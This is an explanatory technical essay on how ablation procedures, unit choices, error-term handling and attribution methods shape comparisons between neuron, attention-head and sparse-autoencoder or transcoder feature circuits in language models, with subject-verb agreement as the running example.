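# How ablation choices affect comparisons between neuron, attention-head and feature circuits

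## Circuits, their units and how ablation tests them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of this work on language models involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal units, sometimes with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The units may be attention heads (fairly large parts of the network), single neurons, or "features" that a second network learns to pick out of the first one's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Researchers test the claim by ablation, which means replacing the activations of some units during a run to remove the information they carry, then measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

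Suppose two teams study the same behaviour in the same model. One reports that a circuit of 200 neurons preserves 75% of the behaviour, and the other that a circuit of 80 learned features preserves 85%. These percentages are comparable only if both teams fed the model the same sentences, measured the same output, replaced the removed activations with the same sort of value, and defined 0% in the same way. Before concluding that features are the better level of description (the kind of unit a circuit consists of), someone also has to decide whether 80 features is really less than 200 neurons. Matching procedures should not be assumed, since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

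### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, the token's embedding, and then runs a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe all of these as communicating through one channel, the residual stream. There is one residual stream vector per token position. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after block i is

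r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. At the end a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Since the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can swap out one term of it and leave the other terms alone, although everything that later layers compute from the sum will then change.

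Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, uses them to sum vectors derived from the residual stream at those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ablate one head and keep the others.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Papers use "neuron" for two different parts of this computation. An MLP activation neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity, and an MLP output coordinate is one coordinate of the shorter vector that the block adds to the stream. *The Emergence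 and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in pythia-1b, a small open model, the hidden vector has 8,192 coordinates and the stream has 2,048. With 16 layers of 8 heads each, the model has 128 heads, 131,072 MLP activation neurons and 32,768 MLP output coordinates at every token position.

The distinction is more than bookkeeping. One could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave as before. Coordinate 517 of an MLP output therefore has no special standing, because an equivalent model would have a different coordinate 517. The hidden vector does not allow this, since the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call a set of coordinates with this standing a privileged basis: the architecture gives the model some reason to line up meaningful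 quantities with single coordinates. (Some reason only. They found MLP neurons hard to interpret in practice.)

Papers use the word "neuron" loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), both count any coordinate of a model's internal vectors as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. Readers need to check which kind of neuron a "neuron circuit" contains, because the choice can greatly affect circuit size. Arora and colleagues got circuits about a hundred times smaller from MLP activation neurons than from MLP output coordinates.

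### Learned features

The third kind of unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, the SAE feature. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant vector, and the error term ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total size of the coefficients, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates.

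Suppose only features 12 and 40 are active on some input, with strengths 3 and 1. Then x = 3v₁₂ + v₄₀ + b + ε. To ablate feature 12 by setting it to zero, a researcher subtracts 3v₁₂ from x and runs the rest of the model. To set it to its average strength over many inputs instead, say 1.2, the researcher subtracts only 1.8v₁₂.

An MLP block's output has a similar form without any autoencoder. It is the sum of the hidden activations, each times a fixed direction (a column of the second matrix), plus a constant if the block has one. Ablating an MLP activation neuron is therefore nearly the same operation as ablating an SAE feature of the MLP output, since each changes one coefficient and keeps the rest. The two differ in where the directions come from and in the error term. The neuron sum is exact, while the feature sum is exact only because ε includes whatever the features miss, which was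 between 1% and 15% of the variance in x in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. They treat ε as one more unit that a circuit can include or leave out. But ε is a whole vector and is not sparse, and they say it can't fairly be compared with a single neuron when counting units.

### The running example: subject-verb agreement

English verbs agree in number with their subjects, and language models learn this early and well. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Several of the studies that compare neurons with features use this task, which has the advantage that changing one word flips the correct answer and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

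The input under study, "The parents", is the clean input. Its partner "The parent" is the corrupted input (some papers say counterfactual). The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference,

m = logit("are") − logit("is")

for the clean sentence, or in general the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. It equals the difference in log probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both words and cancels. So it has a direct reading as odds. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", Yao and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.48 in the fully trained pythia-1b, which puts the typical odds at about 32 to 1 in favour of the right verb.

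Those longer sentences also show why the task involves several kinds of unit. Yao and colleagues divide the minimal task into three steps: detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position just before the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely there. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is three tokens before the position where the model predicts the verb, and only attention can carry the information that far. The subject of "The parents" is already the last token, so the model can in principle predict the verb without moving information between positions. Attention heads may therefore have quite different amounts of work to do in two studies of "agreement".

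*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment as three runs of the model. The first run processes the clean input and stores all activations, and the second does the same for the corrupted input. The third processes one of the two inputs while the researcher overwrites chosen units with their stored values from the other. If the logit difference collapses when one attention head's activation on "The parents" is replaced with its activation on "The parent", that head carried information the answer depended on.

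### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is usually many units, and the test of it is collective. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model over a set of test sentences, and m(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Let m(∅) be the average for the empty circuit, the model with every unit under study ablated. Marks and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

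For completeness, ablate the circuit itself and keep the rest, written M∖C:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.4, the circuit alone 3.1, and the model without the circuit 0.76. Faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75, so the circuit alone keeps three quarters of the behaviour. Completeness is (0.76 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.10, so a tenth of the behaviour remains without the circuit. The name "completeness" is easy to misread, because a lower score is better. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

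The two scores do not have to add up to 1, and faithfulness can exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 short-story prompts, scored on the probability of the expected next word. At 20 neurons, the average faithfulness was 1.01. Values above 1 arise when the neurons outside the circuit have the net effect of lowering that probability, so removing them raises it. For some of the prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but ablating that circuit left much of the probability in place, which faithfulness alone would not have shown. The model probably had a second, redundant route to the same word.

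The empty circuit's score sets the zero of the faithfulness scale. In the example, this score can be 0.4 rather than 0 even if the ablation covers all heads and MLP blocks. The embedding of "parents" still reaches the unembedding through the residual stream, and on its own it can favour words that often follow "parents", including "are". Suppose instead that the run behind m(C) = 3.1 ablated only MLP neurons and left every attention head running. The matching empty circuit would also leave the heads running, and might score 2.2. Faithfulness would then be 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.50 for the same circuit and the same m(C).

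*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets the zero point of its scale by ablating all attention heads and all MLP neurons, but it tests a circuit by ablating only the MLP neurons outside it in layers 16 and later. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above zero. This need not change how neuron circuits rank within the study, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from other studies. Marks and colleagues also restrict their scores, but they do so openly. They evaluate circuits only from layer 2 onward because the earliest layers mostly handle particular words, and the held-out sentences need not contain the words used to find the circuit.

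Other scores are similar to these two but have different names. Yao and colleagues measure necessity as the fraction of the logit difference that vanishes when the circuit is set to its average activation. With the numbers above, that is (4.0 − 0.76) / 4.0 = 0.81, measured from zero rather than from the empty circuit's score. For sufficiency, they run the clean sentence, replace the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence, and measure how far the prediction moves towards the partner's verb. If the two sentences score 4.0 and −4.0 and the exchange brings the first down to −2.0, sufficiency is 6 / 8 = 0.75. They prefer this to faithfulness because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when the circuit is a single component. A sufficiency of 0.75 and a faithfulness of 0.75 measure different things, even though they look alike in a results table.

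### The choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues reduce an ablation test to six choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The kind of part that researchers switch off | Attention heads and MLP blocks; MLP activation neurons; MLP output coordinates; SAE features and error terms |
| Node or edge | How far the replacement reaches | Node: every later part of the model receives it. Edge: only one chosen later unit does |
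| Replacement value | What goes in place of the activation | Zero; a mean; the unit's activation on another input (resample ablation); a fitted constant; an activation from a noisy input |
| Token positions | Where in the sentence the replacement happens | Every position; only some, such as the subject |
| Direction | Which run receives foreign activations | Noising: corrupted activations go into a clean run. Denoising: clean activations go into a corrupted run |
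| Set ablated | Which side of the circuit's boundary changes | The circuit; everything outside it |

The reference distribution is the set of inputs that supplies the means and resampled activations. The fitted constant, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as optimal ablation, is the value that raises the model's loss the least. The noisy input is the original sentence with random noise added to its embeddings. Miller and colleagues also describe a finer unit than the edge, called the branch, which is one complete path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so branches are rarely practical to use. "Ablate" is a slightly misleading word for a denoising run, since the replacement restores information. The measure of output (a logit difference, a probability, the share of right answers) is a further choice in addition to the six.

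Most of these can shift a score by themselves, the replacement value included, and none of them is a property of the circuit.

### How units get into the circuit

Ablation tests a circuit that somebody has already picked. With 131,072 MLP activation neurons per token position in pythia-1b, and far more features than that in a large SAE dictionary, running the model once per unit to find the important ones is slow or hopeless. Researchers therefore estimate each unit's effect from gradients. The estimate is an attribution score. Its simplest form, attribution patching, is

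estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to the activation) × (corrupted activation − clean activation)

Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the logit difference rises by 0.4 when the activation rises by 1. The estimated effect of patching the neuron is 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every unit in the model.

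This linear estimate of a nonlinear function can be poor. Integrated gradients improves on it by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activations; Marks and colleagues use ten. A newer method, relevance patching, takes a single gradient through a version of the model whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their values on the current input. With any of these methods, researchers then rank the units by score, put the top k or all those above a threshold into the circuit, and run the ablation test on held-out sentences. Arora and colleagues choose units on 300 sentence pairs and test on 40 others. Yao and colleagues call attribution a "hypothesis generator", which seems about right.

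Attribution scores each unit on its own, but the test ablates thousands together. Mueller and colleagues point out that effects measured separately may not reliably predict the effect of removing many parts at once. The ranking may also assume a different replacement from the one used in the test. In the paired experiments of Arora and colleagues, for example, the scores are based on replacing a neuron's value with its value from the partner sentence, but the test replaces it with a mean.

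A low faithfulness score may mean that the behaviour is spread over many units at that level of description, or that the attribution method picked the wrong ones. *RelP* (2025), which introduced relevance patching under that name, compared it with integrated gradients on agreement in Pythia-70M. Relevance patching raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits and of feature circuits without attention and MLP error terms. If a new method helps one kind of unit more than the other, the faithfulness gap between them changes even though the model has not. Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching closed the remaining gap between neurons and features in their comparison.

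## Choosing which neurons, heads and features to compare

Two studies of subject-verb agreement disagree about whether feature circuits are smaller than neuron circuits. Marks and colleagues found in 2024 that feature circuits were far smaller. Arora and colleagues ran nearly the same test in 2026, with the same four kinds of sentence and a version of the same code, and found the two about equally small. They also changed the setup one piece at a time, so we can tell which changes mattered.

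### Features ahead by a wide margin

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Their simplest task has only a subject ("The parents"). In another, the model must supply the verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), where "managers" is the subject. In the remaining two, the model must match the verb to the subject despite a nearer noun, which is in either a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

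Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For the neuron circuits, they applied the same selection method, integrated gradients, to single coordinates instead of SAE features. Their "neurons" therefore include coordinates of the MLP output but not of the MLP's hidden layer, as Arora and colleagues later pointed out.

To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its mean, computed separately for each token position. For example, they set a unit at the second token to its average over the second tokens of all the sentences. Because the sentences mix singular and plural subjects, this average preserves information that the subject token is a noun but obscures whether it is singular or plural. They scored the circuits from layer 2 onward.

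Averaged over the four tasks, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Completeness pointed the same way. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit was enough to wipe out the model's performance, and with neurons it took hundreds. (The average covers some hard cases. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuit that they examined by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of just 0.21.)

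Some of the features' success came from the error terms. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs, the highest score a feature circuit could reach fell sharply. It fell less when they removed the error terms of the attention and MLP SAEs.

### Neurons from the hidden layer

Arora and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the existing Llama Scope SAEs, which have 8 features for every coordinate of the activation. They also ablated to the mean. One of their options was MLP output coordinates, so their experiment included a repeat of the 2024 comparison, in which features again performed far better. The larger model and different SAEs therefore can't explain the change in conclusion.

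Moving the neuron circuits to the hidden layer made them about a hundred times smaller at the same faithfulness and removed most of the gap between them and the feature circuits.

The structure of an MLP block makes a difference of this size plausible. A hidden neuron writes to the residual stream along one direction, which generally has a nonzero component along nearly every output coordinate. A circuit of hidden neurons can therefore keep that neuron's contribution with one unit, while a circuit of output coordinates needs nearly all the coordinates, or about 2,000 units at that token in a model as wide as pythia-1b. Arora and colleagues point to the privileged basis, and report that the attribution scores of MLP activation neurons have a wider spread and more outliers than those of other units, so the top few hundred account for more of the total effect. They also report that top-scoring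 MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers, while top-scoring activation neurons are spread more evenly through the model.

With integrated gradients, features still needed somewhat fewer units than MLP activation neurons. Relevance patching closed that gap. In Llama, the parts that it freezes are the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer, and the sigmoid inside each MLP neuron. Freezing the sigmoid leaves a complication. A hidden neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that it computes from the stream, a gate g and a value u, so with the sigmoid frozen at s its activation is

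h = s · g · u

The usual way to assign credit is to multiply each input by its gradient, but this counts the product s × g × u twice, once through g and once through u. With s = 0.5, g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron's activation is 3 but the credit adds up to 6. A path through three MLP blocks would get eight times the correct credit. The method therefore halves the gradient at every such product, so that the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. These adjustments affect only the choice of units, because the ablation test runs on the original model.

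About 200 neurons selected in this way gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The table ranks the results in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four tasks.

| Neuron circuits built from | Selection | Replacement value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | Integrated gradients, paired sentences | Mean | Features far ahead |
| MLP activation neurons | Integrated gradients, paired sentences | Mean | Features slightly ahead |
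| MLP activation neurons | Relevance patching, paired sentences | Mean | About even |
| MLP activation neurons | Either method, unpaired sentences | Mean | Neurons smallest |
| MLP activation neurons | Either method, unpaired sentences | Zero | Neurons smallest |

Arora and colleagues repeated the paired comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. In the 2B model, MLP activation neurons again gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than MLP outputs did, and the 9B model showed the same pattern. They are more cautious when comparing neurons with features, writing that neurons "approach" SAE performance or "remain competitive" with it. In the 2B model, a dictionary of 65 thousand features did not give noticeably smaller feature circuits than one of 16 thousand. These replications support a near tie between neurons and features more than an advantage for either.

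### Selecting without pairs, and ablating to zero

For the last two rows of the table, Arora and colleagues selected units using single sentences instead of matched pairs, because for many behaviours nobody knows how to write a matching sentence that flips the answer. They scored each unit by the effect of its whole activation rather than by the difference between two activations.

Scoring neurons with or without prompt pairs can change their ranking a good deal. Suppose neuron A has activation 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", neuron B has 3.0 on both, and raising either neuron's activation by 1 adds 0.4 to the logit difference. With pairs, A scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and B scores 0. Without pairs, A scores 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 and B scores 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2, so B ranks first although its activation is the same for singular and plural. If B's mean activation is also 3.0, keeping B in the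 circuit adds nothing to the logit difference under mean ablation but adds 1.2 under zero ablation.

The order of the levels did not depend on the replacement value here, even though the scores measure distance from zero and should suit a test that ablates to zero. MLP activation neurons gave the smallest circuits under both mean and zero ablation, and relevance patching beat integrated gradients both times.

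In this comparison, then, two choices moved the verdict: the site from which the neurons came, and the attribution method that ranked them. The replacement value did not move it. The evidence for that last point is thinner than for the other two, because the zero-ablation check covers only the unpaired setting and only agreement. Zero and the mean are also both constants, the same for every sentence, although zero can push a unit to a value that it rarely takes. The check leaves open what would have happened with activations resampled from other sentences. (One appendix describes the agreement experiments as using counterfactual activations, but the methods section and its formula define mean ablation, which is presumably what the experiments used.)

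### What to do with the error terms

A feature circuit has error terms, unlike a circuit of MLP activation neurons, so it needs a rule for handling them. The three options are to treat the error terms as nodes that a circuit may include, leave them all in place, or ablate them all.

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.4. The circuit has 80 features.

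| Error terms | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six enter the circuit as nodes; the rest ablated | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| All ablated | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| All kept, but ablated in the empty circuit | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| All kept, in the empty circuit too | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.81 |

Every row uses the same 80 features. A neuron circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 would score lower than these features under three of the rules and higher under the other.

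Marks and colleagues count error terms as nodes, and Arora and colleagues follow them. An error term enters the circuit if its attribution score exceeds the threshold for features. The argument for this rule is that it accounts for the whole model and shows where the SAEs fall short. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, less of the total effect ran through the error nodes. But the rule also counts a whole vector as one node, so feature circuits can be larger than their node count suggests. The near tie in Llama therefore, if anything, slightly overstates how well features do.

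Ablating all the errors restricts the circuit to the parts that someone might be able to interpret, which is what most people want from a feature circuit. But the score then also includes general damage to the model, and the amount depends on where the SAE sits. An MLP output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so ablating its error removes part of one term. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole sum up to that layer, so its error can include a little of everything that earlier layers wrote. This is probably why removing the residual-stream errors did so much more damage in Pythia-70M.

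Keeping all the errors avoids the damage caused by removing them and isolates the effect of choosing different features, but it also lets unexplained information through. The empty circuit should therefore keep the errors too, as in the last row, or the comparison will attribute their effects to the features. Reassuringly, ablating a few features in Pythia-70M eliminated agreement even with every error term left in place, so the errors alone could not perform the task there. The model may still need the errors to work properly, which would explain why removing them also does harm.

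### Which parts of the model keep running

Under the definitions of Arora and colleagues, the test of an MLP neuron circuit ablates the other MLP neurons, while the attention heads keep running and respond to whatever the altered residual stream contains. In Llama, a circuit of 200 neurons (counting a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions) has near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, meaning that it restores nearly all of the performance lost when every MLP neuron is set to its mean. This is not an almost complete account of agreement, because the test does not examine how the heads carry the subject's number to the verb.

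For the comparison between MLP neurons and MLP features this does little harm, since both levels get the same help from the heads. Mean ablation even gives the two levels the same zero point. In a model like Llama, whose MLP blocks have no added constant, the mean of a block's output m follows from its hidden activations hⱼ and their directions wⱼ:

mean(m) = Σⱼ mean(hⱼ) wⱼ

For SAE features of the same output, with the error term counted as one of the units,

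mean(m) = Σᵢ mean(fᵢ) vᵢ + b + mean(ε)

Setting every unit to its mean produces the same vector at all three levels, including when the units are output coordinates. All three levels therefore have the same empty circuit, so a faithfulness of 0.75 means the same thing at each, provided that the means come from the same sentences and positions. Under zero ablation, the empty circuits are no longer all the same, because the SAE's constant b remains after all the features and the error are set to zero.

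Circuits built from residual-stream units have a different zero point, because ablating every coordinate of the stream at some layer overwrites everything the model has computed by then, including the heads' outputs. Curves for MLP units and residual-stream units can be plotted on the same graph, but the MLP curve measures how few units can stand in for the MLP blocks, while the residual-stream curve measures how few can carry everything computed up to that layer.

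*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether the same neurons handle sums written as equations, as Python code and as word problems. It ablates a much narrower set of components, only the MLP neurons from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B onward, so all attention heads and everything in the first half of the model keep running.

The boundary is based on a probing experiment in which a linear classifier was trained at each layer to read the answer off the residual stream. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. If the answer only forms there, it makes sense to look for the neurons that compute it in the later layers and to leave alone the heads that bring the operands to the last token. With a few hundred shared neurons per layer, faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model.

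The narrow scope suits the question in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, which limits its claim to arithmetic "within the late-layer MLPs". That scope would be a poor basis for ranking neurons against heads or against features from every layer, because a circuit has less to replace when the test ablates less of the model. A neuron circuit tested with sixteen layers and all the heads intact can look very faithful next to a feature circuit tested without them.

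### Giving each level an equally good selection method

In Arora and colleagues' paired agreement experiments, relevance patching most visibly improved circuits of MLP activation neurons. It also raised the faithfulness of MLP outputs and of the residual stream. It helped SAE features of the MLP outputs slightly, but did not help SAE features of the residual stream.

This result has two possible explanations. Integrated gradients may already have picked close to the best features while choosing neurons badly, which would make the new comparison fairer. Or relevance patching may happen to suit neurons, and another method might improve the choice of features just as much and reopen the gap. The agreement experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare estimates with each other, not with the best possible circuit at each level. Finding that circuit is infeasible,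 but researchers can check the estimates against real interventions.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* includes such a check. It first uses attribution patching to find 2,000 candidate neurons per layer. It then patches each candidate in a separate run, replacing the neuron's activation at the last token with its activation on another problem, and ranks the candidates again by the measured effect. This takes far more compute than attribution patching. But if neurons and features both went through a second stage with the same number of candidates and the same replacement, the first stage would be less likely to explain a gap between them. The second stage would still score one unit at a time, so two redundant neurons could both look unimportant.

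Size is an obstacle to equal treatment. Methods that are affordable for a few thousand model components can be out of reach for large SAE dictionaries, which tempts researchers to use a cheaper method for the features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, built a method for exactly this case. It records activations in one forward pass and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts later units from earlier ones, keeping only the strongest connections. There are no interventions and no gradients through the language model. (They too call the outputs of attention and MLP modules "neurons".)

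On benchmark models with known circuits, Yin and colleagues used regression to recover structures about as accurately as intervention-based methods, and much faster. But the regression identifies dependencies between units, and a dependency need not matter for the behaviour. They say that methods which learn a mask, a set of on-off switches over units or connections, optimise faithfulness directly and offer guarantees that theirs lacks. Picking neurons with a learned mask and features with a regression would therefore give the neurons an advantage on an ablation test, because only the neurons would have been selected for faithfulness.

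However, optimising the selection heavily for the score can also mislead, because a search that tries many subsets may find one that gives the right answers in a way the full model does not. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines small circuits found by a pruning algorithm in models trained to have few nonzero weights. It gives four lines of evidence that these circuits are unfaithful, and warns that optimising only for small size and high task performance can produce misleading explanations. A lead of a few units after heavy optimisation is therefore weak evidence that one level of description is better than another.

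### A reply from transcoder researchers

Much of the work on feature circuits has moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a sparse set of features, so it approximates the block's computation as well as its result. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) argues that SAE features are poorly suited to tracing circuits through MLP blocks, because each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing them all makes the circuit intractably large.

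The agreement experiments of Arora and colleagues compare neurons only with SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoders. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the 50 or so most active neurons at each token. The neurons then have an error term, as transcoders do, because 50 neurons don't add up to the full MLP output.

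Shabalin and Piotrowski's main test replaces MLP blocks and measures how much of the variance in the block's output is lost and how much the model's next-token probabilities change (the KL divergence). Transcoder researchers had reported in 2025 that pruned neurons do worse than transcoders on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same in Gemma 3 4B. They then trained one linear map to correct the pruned output. With the map, the neurons beat the transcoders on next-token probabilities but still did clearly worse at reconstructing the block's output. This result held across several models.

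They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That may be right, but some of the neurons' advantage on next-token probabilities may come from a difference in training. The added map was trained to minimise the KL divergence as well as the reconstruction error, while transcoders normally learn from reconstruction alone.

In a test closer to circuit analysis, whether features scored higher than neurons depended on the type of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced graphs of influence for 30 prompts and scored how much of the influence ran through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but transcoders of another design, which keep a fixed number of features at each token, did not.

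The same paper also suggests why the two levels can end up so close. Many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons, reading and writing along similar directions to a neuron's (with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both). Shabalin and Piotrowski found such neuron features in all 13 open-source transcoders they examined. These features are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire often, and in the late layers they typically account for about half or more of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the influence graphs for every transcoder but one. They were much rarer in early layers.

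Neuron features are also more stable than other transcoder features across training runs. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features in the smallest dictionary (32 thousand features) had a close match in the new one, compared with only about 2,200 of the roughly 24,000 other features. A feature circuit found with one dictionary may therefore contain many units that a second training run would not produce. Comparisons that use a single dictionary per site, as most do, give little evidence of how much the result would change with another.

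Neurons can also be worse than features at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, while the share for neurons was close to zero. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest activations, but harder over their full range. Agreement depends on a common distinction that neurons seem to represent well, but a task that depends on a rare phrase might well favour features, even with the best choice of neurons.

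Interpretability is separate from size. Crowdworkers in a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues rated features as much easier to interpret than neurons, though again those neurons did not come from the hidden layer. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 MLP activation neurons for agreement across a prepositional phrase and could make sense of many of them. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. In general, middle-layer neurons at the subject track its number, and very late ones at the last noun track the number of the upcoming verb. But Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

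### Where attention heads fit in

Few comparisons include attention heads. The agreement experiments cover attention only through coordinates and SAE features of the attention output. Neither is equivalent to a head, because one head can write to every coordinate of that output and one SAE feature can combine several heads.

Arora and colleagues also report results at a coarser level, on the MIB benchmark, where the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The benchmark's score averages the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, relevance patching and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08 over five tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, while random selection averaged 0.74. Switching from attribution patching to relevance patching had brought neurons level with features, but it made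 almost no difference here, even with the best variant of relevance patching.

These numbers aren't comparable to the agreement results because the tasks differ, the circuits consist of connections between components, and the replacement values come from counterfactual inputs instead of means. The benchmark also has no neuron or feature circuits to compare with the heads.

A direct comparison would need to open the same parts of the model to ablation at all three levels. Tests of neuron circuits usually leave every head running. Tests of head circuits usually ablate both heads and MLP blocks, but keeping a block keeps all of its thousands of neurons at every token position. Each test therefore leaves intact some components that the other could ablate. One could instead ablate both attention and MLPs everywhere and change only the size of the units. The coarse level would use heads and MLP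 blocks, the middle level heads and MLP activation neurons, and the fine level features of the attention and MLP outputs. The full model would then be the same in all three cases, and so would the empty circuit under mean ablation, provided its error terms are ablated along with the features.

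## Choosing the value that replaces an ablated activation

Researchers who agree on the units and on which parts of the model to ablate must still choose a value to replace each ablated activation. The neuron in the earlier example has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each increase of 1 in its activation adds 0.4 to the logit difference. On the plural sentence, replacing its activation with the value from the singular sentence lowers the logit difference by 0.6. Setting it to zero lowers the logit difference by 0.8, and setting it to its average over the two sentences, 1.25, lowers it by 0.3.

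Changing the replacement value multiplies the effects of different units by different factors. Because faithfulness is a ratio, the change would not matter if the factor were the same for every unit. The factor can also vary systematically between heads, neurons and features, in which case the replacement value can affect which level looks best.

### What each value removes, keeps and costs

Zero ablation doesn't require computing a replacement value, but it removes everything a unit adds, including any part that is the same on every input. Suppose an attention head always adds a certain vector to the residual stream, plus a small correction that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so zeroing the head disturbs them for reasons unrelated to subject-verb agreement. When Li and Janson (2024) use zero ablation in *Optimal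 ablation for interpretability*, they don't ablate the first token position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token stands out.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of an activation and removes the variation around it. If the means come from agreement sentences, a circuit needs only the units whose activations differ between those sentences. This is convenient for studying agreement but leaves out much of what the model needs to produce any verb at all. Collecting the means also requires a set of forward passes. Li and Janson use 20,000 prompts and average each token position separately, except for the later positions, which they pool. Without pooling, if only one prompt had a 21st token, the mean at that position would be the prompt's own activation, so ablating to it would remove nothing.

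Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. The replacements are values the unit actually takes, and they vary from run to run as normal activations do. This removes the information about the current input but adds information about a different one. It also requires extra forward passes and enough random draws to average out the noise.

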